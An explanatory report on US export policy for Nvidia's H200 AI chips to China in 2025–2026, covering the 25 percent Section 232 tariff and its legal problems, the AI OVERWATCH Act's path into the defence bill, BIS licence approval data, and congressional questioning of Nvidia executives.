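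The tariff is 25 percent of the value of certain advanced chips. Importers owe nothing on chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups or public agencies, or for consumer and industrial products used outside data centres. The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the American supply chain. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* sums up the chips still subject to the tariff as those "not intended for use in the United States".

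The proclamation also rules out drawback, a refund of import duties that companies can often claim when they re-export the goods. Without that exclusion, Nvidia might have recovered most of the tariff once the chips left for China.

A $100 million order shows how the two schemes differ:

| | H20, August 2025 deal | H200, January 2026 tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Taiwan to China | Taiwan to the United States, then to China |
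| Amount owed | $15 million | $25 million, if the chips' import value is also $100 million |
| When | After the sale, with no published deadline | When the chips enter the United States |
| Law behind it | No published statute or regulation | Section 232 and the January proclamation |

If Nvidia cannot raise its price, it keeps $85 million of the H20 order and $75 million of the H200 order, before costs. The tariff is also riskier for Nvidia because it is due earlier. If China blocked the H20s, Nvidia would have no revenue to share, but if China blocked the H200s after they had entered the United States, Nvidia would already owe the $25 million and could not get it back by selling the chips in another foreign country.

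Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. Its shipments then made up less than 1 percent of quarterly data-centre revenue, but the following quarter it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China before it stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

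If the import value of those chips was close to their sale price, the tariff on them came to about $600 million. So the government has almost certainly collected far more from the H200 than it could have from the few H20s Nvidia sold under licence.

### Whether the tariff solves the legal problems

The change to a tariff helps the administration most on the power to tax. Congress gave the president authority over imports in Section 232, so he no longer has to claim that he can raise money without Congress. The government also has a better defense against the claim that it violates ECRA's fee ban, because customs officers collect the tariff and BIS charges nothing.

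Dong thinks neither answer works. She argues that the government has only changed where it collects the money, from the licensing desk to the port. Nvidia's own account supports her. The company said in its May 2026 filing that its licences require an inspection in the United States, so any H200 shipped under them would incur the tariff.

She also argues that the tariff has little to do with the security threat Trump described. He said the country relied too much on foreign chips, then exempted nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use. The proclamation justifies this on the grounds that the exempted imports help build the American supply chain and the others do not. But chips that stop in the United States for a test on their way to China do not make the country more dependent on foreign chips. A court might still defer to the president, because Section 232 gives him wide discretion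 to decide what threatens national security.

The change may have weakened the administration's position on the Export Clause. The H20 could go straight from Taiwan to China, but the H200 has to be shipped from the United States, so Packard's point about geography no longer helps. The government can reply that the duty is due when the chips arrive, before any export has begun. That would be a good defence of an ordinary tariff, but this one depends on where the chips are going next, which makes it sound a lot like a duty imposed because of "intended exportation".

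The government also could not easily call the tariff a fee for the security review. A private laboratory does the testing, and the tariff, at 25 percent of a chip's value, has no obvious connection to the cost of testing.

If the government only wanted to inspect the H200s, heise online suggested, Nvidia could have them made at TSMC's factory in Arizona. Nobody would then be importing the chips, so the tariff would not apply, and the administration would have to tax the export openly to get its 25 percent.

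### Who could sue

To sue, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing an injury that the government's action caused and that a court could remedy. IBM and U.S. Shoe had standing because each had paid a tax and wanted its money back. Nvidia and AMD are in the best position to sue now, but the lawyer writing for Cato suggested that they preferred the deal to the risk of losing the Chinese market again, and might also fear retaliation from the White House.

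Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Huawei competes with Nvidia in China, and American cloud companies could lose Chinese customers who buy chips instead of renting them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese firms that receive the chips, and American buyers might face delays or higher prices.

Most of these companies have the same difficulty, because their harm would come from the licences rather than the payment. They would be no better off if a court struck down the payment and left the licences in place. Dong answers that Trump's remarks suggest he would not have allowed the licences without the money, but a judge might want stronger proof.

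States that tax Nvidia's profits, such as California, avoid this difficulty because the payment itself reduces those profits and therefore the state's tax revenue. Nvidia's statement that it absorbed the whole tariff would help a state show that it had lost money, although the state would still have to work out how much.

ECRA also protects BIS from most ordinary lawsuits over its decisions. Dong argues that courts can still intervene when an agency plainly breaks a specific ban, and that the ban on fees is specific enough. In January 2026 she was still urging someone to sue. By early December there was no reported court ruling on either charge. Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, its rivals and customers would find it harder to show they face immediate harm. Nvidia could still sue to recover the tariff it already paid.

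## What did the committee do, and what did it find out?

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump approved sales of the H200. The Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill in January, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put a version of it into the annual defence bill. That version would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months but still allow H200 sales. Committee members also spent much of the year trying to find out how many chips BIS had cleared for China. In November Mast published the figure, which was almost 880,000 in six months, although probably far fewer had shipped.

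### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

As introduced, Mast's bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela. Congress would have 30 days to review a sale and could block it by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales in a similar way since 1976.

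Blocking a sale would still be hard, because Trump could veto a joint resolution against a sale his administration wanted. In 2019 he vetoed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. In practice, the bill would mainly give Congress advance notice of each sale and delay the chips for 30 days.

The administration would also need verifiable safeguards against military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses, and would have to ensure that the exports did not leave American buyers short of chips. Before any sale, it would have to write a strategy that assessed China's chip production. That would require it to defend the kind of forecast about Huawei that John Moolenaar had questioned a week before Mast introduced the bill.

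Gregory Meeks introduced a simpler bill that December that would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200, to countries of concern. The committee had not marked up Meeks's bill when it took up Mast's in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

At that markup Mast replaced his original text with a bipartisan compromise that sets two thresholds of chip power. Exporters need a licence to sell chips that fall between the two, such as the H200, and Congress can try to block the licence. The bill prohibits selling chips above the higher threshold, such as Blackwell chips, to countries of concern. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* describes the result as a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

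The compromise would also write some of the security conditions in BIS's January rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). If Congress passed the bill, BIS could not drop those conditions by issuing another rule.

### The markup of January 21, 2026

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, both Republicans, voted no without explaining why at the meeting. McCormick had supported the H200 policy at the House Science Committee a week earlier. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present. He said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would delay chip production, so he suggested moving it to the start.

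David Sacks had opposed the bill on X the week before, sharing a post that argued it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China and adding, "Correct." The post also alleged that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating the bill. Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China if he wanted, but "I advise the opposite." Only a month earlier, Mast had defended the H200 decision on Fox News.

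Mast presented the bill as support for Trump's existing limits on the most advanced chips. The bill did match his policy on Blackwell, which the administration was already keeping out of China. But Sacks reasonably objected that it would limit Trump's flexibility. Trump had reversed the H20 restriction during trade talks, and a two-year ban would prevent him from doing the same with Blackwell.

Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist, also attacked the bill, and other critics online called it pro-China and anti-Trump. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said at the markup that "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists" had spread lies and half-truths about the bill. Bill Huizenga said people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions. Neither man named a payer in the remarks that Roll Call and Axios reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy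 group that had endorsed the bill, lobbied for it by giving the committee's Republicans a fact sheet answering the objections.

Every Democrat who voted supported the bill, even though it left H200 sales possible. Meeks said he wished it had banned them, but he valued the halt on Blackwell sales and thought the new requirements would delay H200 sales and give Congress a chance to review them.

Democrats had little hope of getting more from the committee. Gabe Amo proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security. It would not have blocked any sales, but the committee still rejected it along party lines. Mast said the statement would "disregard" the conditions the bill placed on sales. Most of the committee's Republicans were willing to restrict Trump's future decisions but not to formally criticise the one he had just made.

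### From the committee to the defence bill

The bill's prospects in the full House depended heavily on Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who had not taken a position at the time of the markup. Its supporters found another route in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip measure by Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but lawmakers removed it from the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing.

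In July 2026 Banks got his own version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. His version shortened the ban on the most advanced chips to 18 months. For weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, take factory capacity from other chips, break the rules on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. The department would also have to license each of these exports individually.

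Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that two other export-control measures went into the NDAA alongside it, and that Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed an NDAA by mid-October.

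Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, first backed the chip measures on December 3, 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills.

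The table compares the versions.

| Version | Blackwell-class chips | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeks's bill, December 2025 | Ban | Ban |
| Mast's bill as introduced, December 2025 | 30-day review by Congress | 30-day review by Congress |
| Mast's bill after markup, January 2026 | Two-year ban | Licence, which Congress could block |
| Banks's version, July 2026 | 18-month ban | Licence, after Commerce certifies supply and security conditions |
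| Agreement that Faisal describes, December 2026 | Ban of at least 18 months | Licence, with 30 days for Congress to block it |

The shorter ban could matter to Trump. If he signed the NDAA in December 2026 and the ban began then, the 18-month version would end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. A two-year ban would last almost until the end of his term. As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, and neither house had voted on it.

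### Asking for the licence records

Meeks began asking for records before BIS published its H200 rule. On December 22, 2025, he and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. ECRA let them request records without a Republican's consent. They asked Kessler to provide, by January 12, applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind each decision, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). They also wanted him to brief their committees before BIS approved any H200 licence.

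BIS announced its new rule the day after that deadline. In March 2026 Meeks and Warren complained about the response to their request.

Officials gave the committee some information in public, mostly about shipments. On February 24 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, testified that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked him how many the department had approved for sale. On July 14 Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". The Standard reported that he also said his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. Congress therefore had at least some of the licence data four months before the public did.

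Members also questioned enforcement at the July hearing. Huizenga was angry about BIS guidance from May on a possible loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips, and he asked why it let them keep the chips. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report their own violations, and Huizenga called this "unacceptable". Meeks pointed out that the department had added no Chinese companies to its export blacklist since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

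Kessler blamed some of the bureau's difficulties on a staff shortage. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) wrote that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS had 25 of these officials overseas and wanted 65. He cited an indictment in a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia, but the statement did not mention the H200.

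### The licence data

Mast published the data on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called the release the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

Under ECRA, a committee can obtain such records much more easily than it can publish them. The committee and its members may not disclose information that companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Mast's announcement cited his authority under ECRA and did not mention a committee vote.

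The figures cover December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). BIS approved about 26 percent of the chips companies asked for, though applications for some of the rest may still have been pending. The total leaves out later approvals, such as those Reuters reported in July for a unit of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and two other firms.

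Even so, 879,868 is more than four times the 200,000 AI chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. If companies had shipped all 879,868, China's supply of advanced chips would have grown greatly, which was the critics' main fear.

BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies when Mast released the data. Together they were approved for 272,000 chips, about 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former US official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

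The 31 percent figure is based on approvals, although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China". The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their purchases, so BIS did not knowingly license all 272,000 chips to listed companies. The list does not itself prohibit exports, but BIS's own rule bars sales to military users, and the Pentagon's concerns about a buyer are an obvious reason to examine its application more closely.

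Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than BIS approved. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. If Tencent was one of them, it got about 7 percent of its approved total. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the autumn quarter were $2.4 billion, which would cover only 240,000 chips even at $10,000 each, and the real price is probably much higher. Peters and Kessler may therefore have described the shipments accurately, but people who heard only their testimony would have had little idea how many chips BIS was prepared to let China buy.

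The Commerce Department replied that it based its H200 licensing on the January rule, which imposes significant extra security requirements. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approved volumes were small compared with the 3.4 million chips companies had requested, but not compared with Huawei's output.

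When he released the documents, Mast also accused Nvidia of asking to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help it sell to Chinese companies. The announcement did not name the fronts or explain the evidence against them.

### The interviews with Huang and Teter

The Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China questioned Jensen Huang under oath on December 1, 2026. Their inquiry opened after reports of his relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which he denied she had. The interview lasted nearly 12 hours, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). Three days later, Mast and Moolenaar released the transcript with lists of passages they considered damaging to him.

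Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the interview he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it had happened, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He called it a "complex problem" but would not say whether he stood by his earlier statement. The index to the transcript in the committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) says he admitted there was evidence of smuggling, which is a stronger admission than having seen reports. But his position had clearly changed, because he acknowledged at a public Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

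The committees also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials had investigated over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold it, what checks Nvidia had made or why the sales had stopped. The day before the interview, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits, as Faisal reported.

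Huang said it would be good for America to sell Blackwell chips to China, which neither the administration nor Mast's bill would allow. He also agreed that advanced chip sales needed strong licensing rules, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). But he repeatedly said he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and deferred to the government on them. That makes Nvidia's 2025 assurance about the H20's military value look less well founded.

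Huang told the committees that Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. They interviewed Teter the next day. Moolenaar complained afterwards that Teter too had failed to give straight answers about compliance (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

Teter also testified about the White House's expectation of a share of Nvidia's chip sales to China and the company's efforts to negotiate export conditions, according to *Every time Trump was mentioned in Nvidia lawyer's testimony* (Gooding, 2026). This fits what Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had told investors about the H20 payments in August 2025.

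The Foreign Affairs Committee had also planned to question Kessler on December 3, but it is unclear whether that hearing took place.
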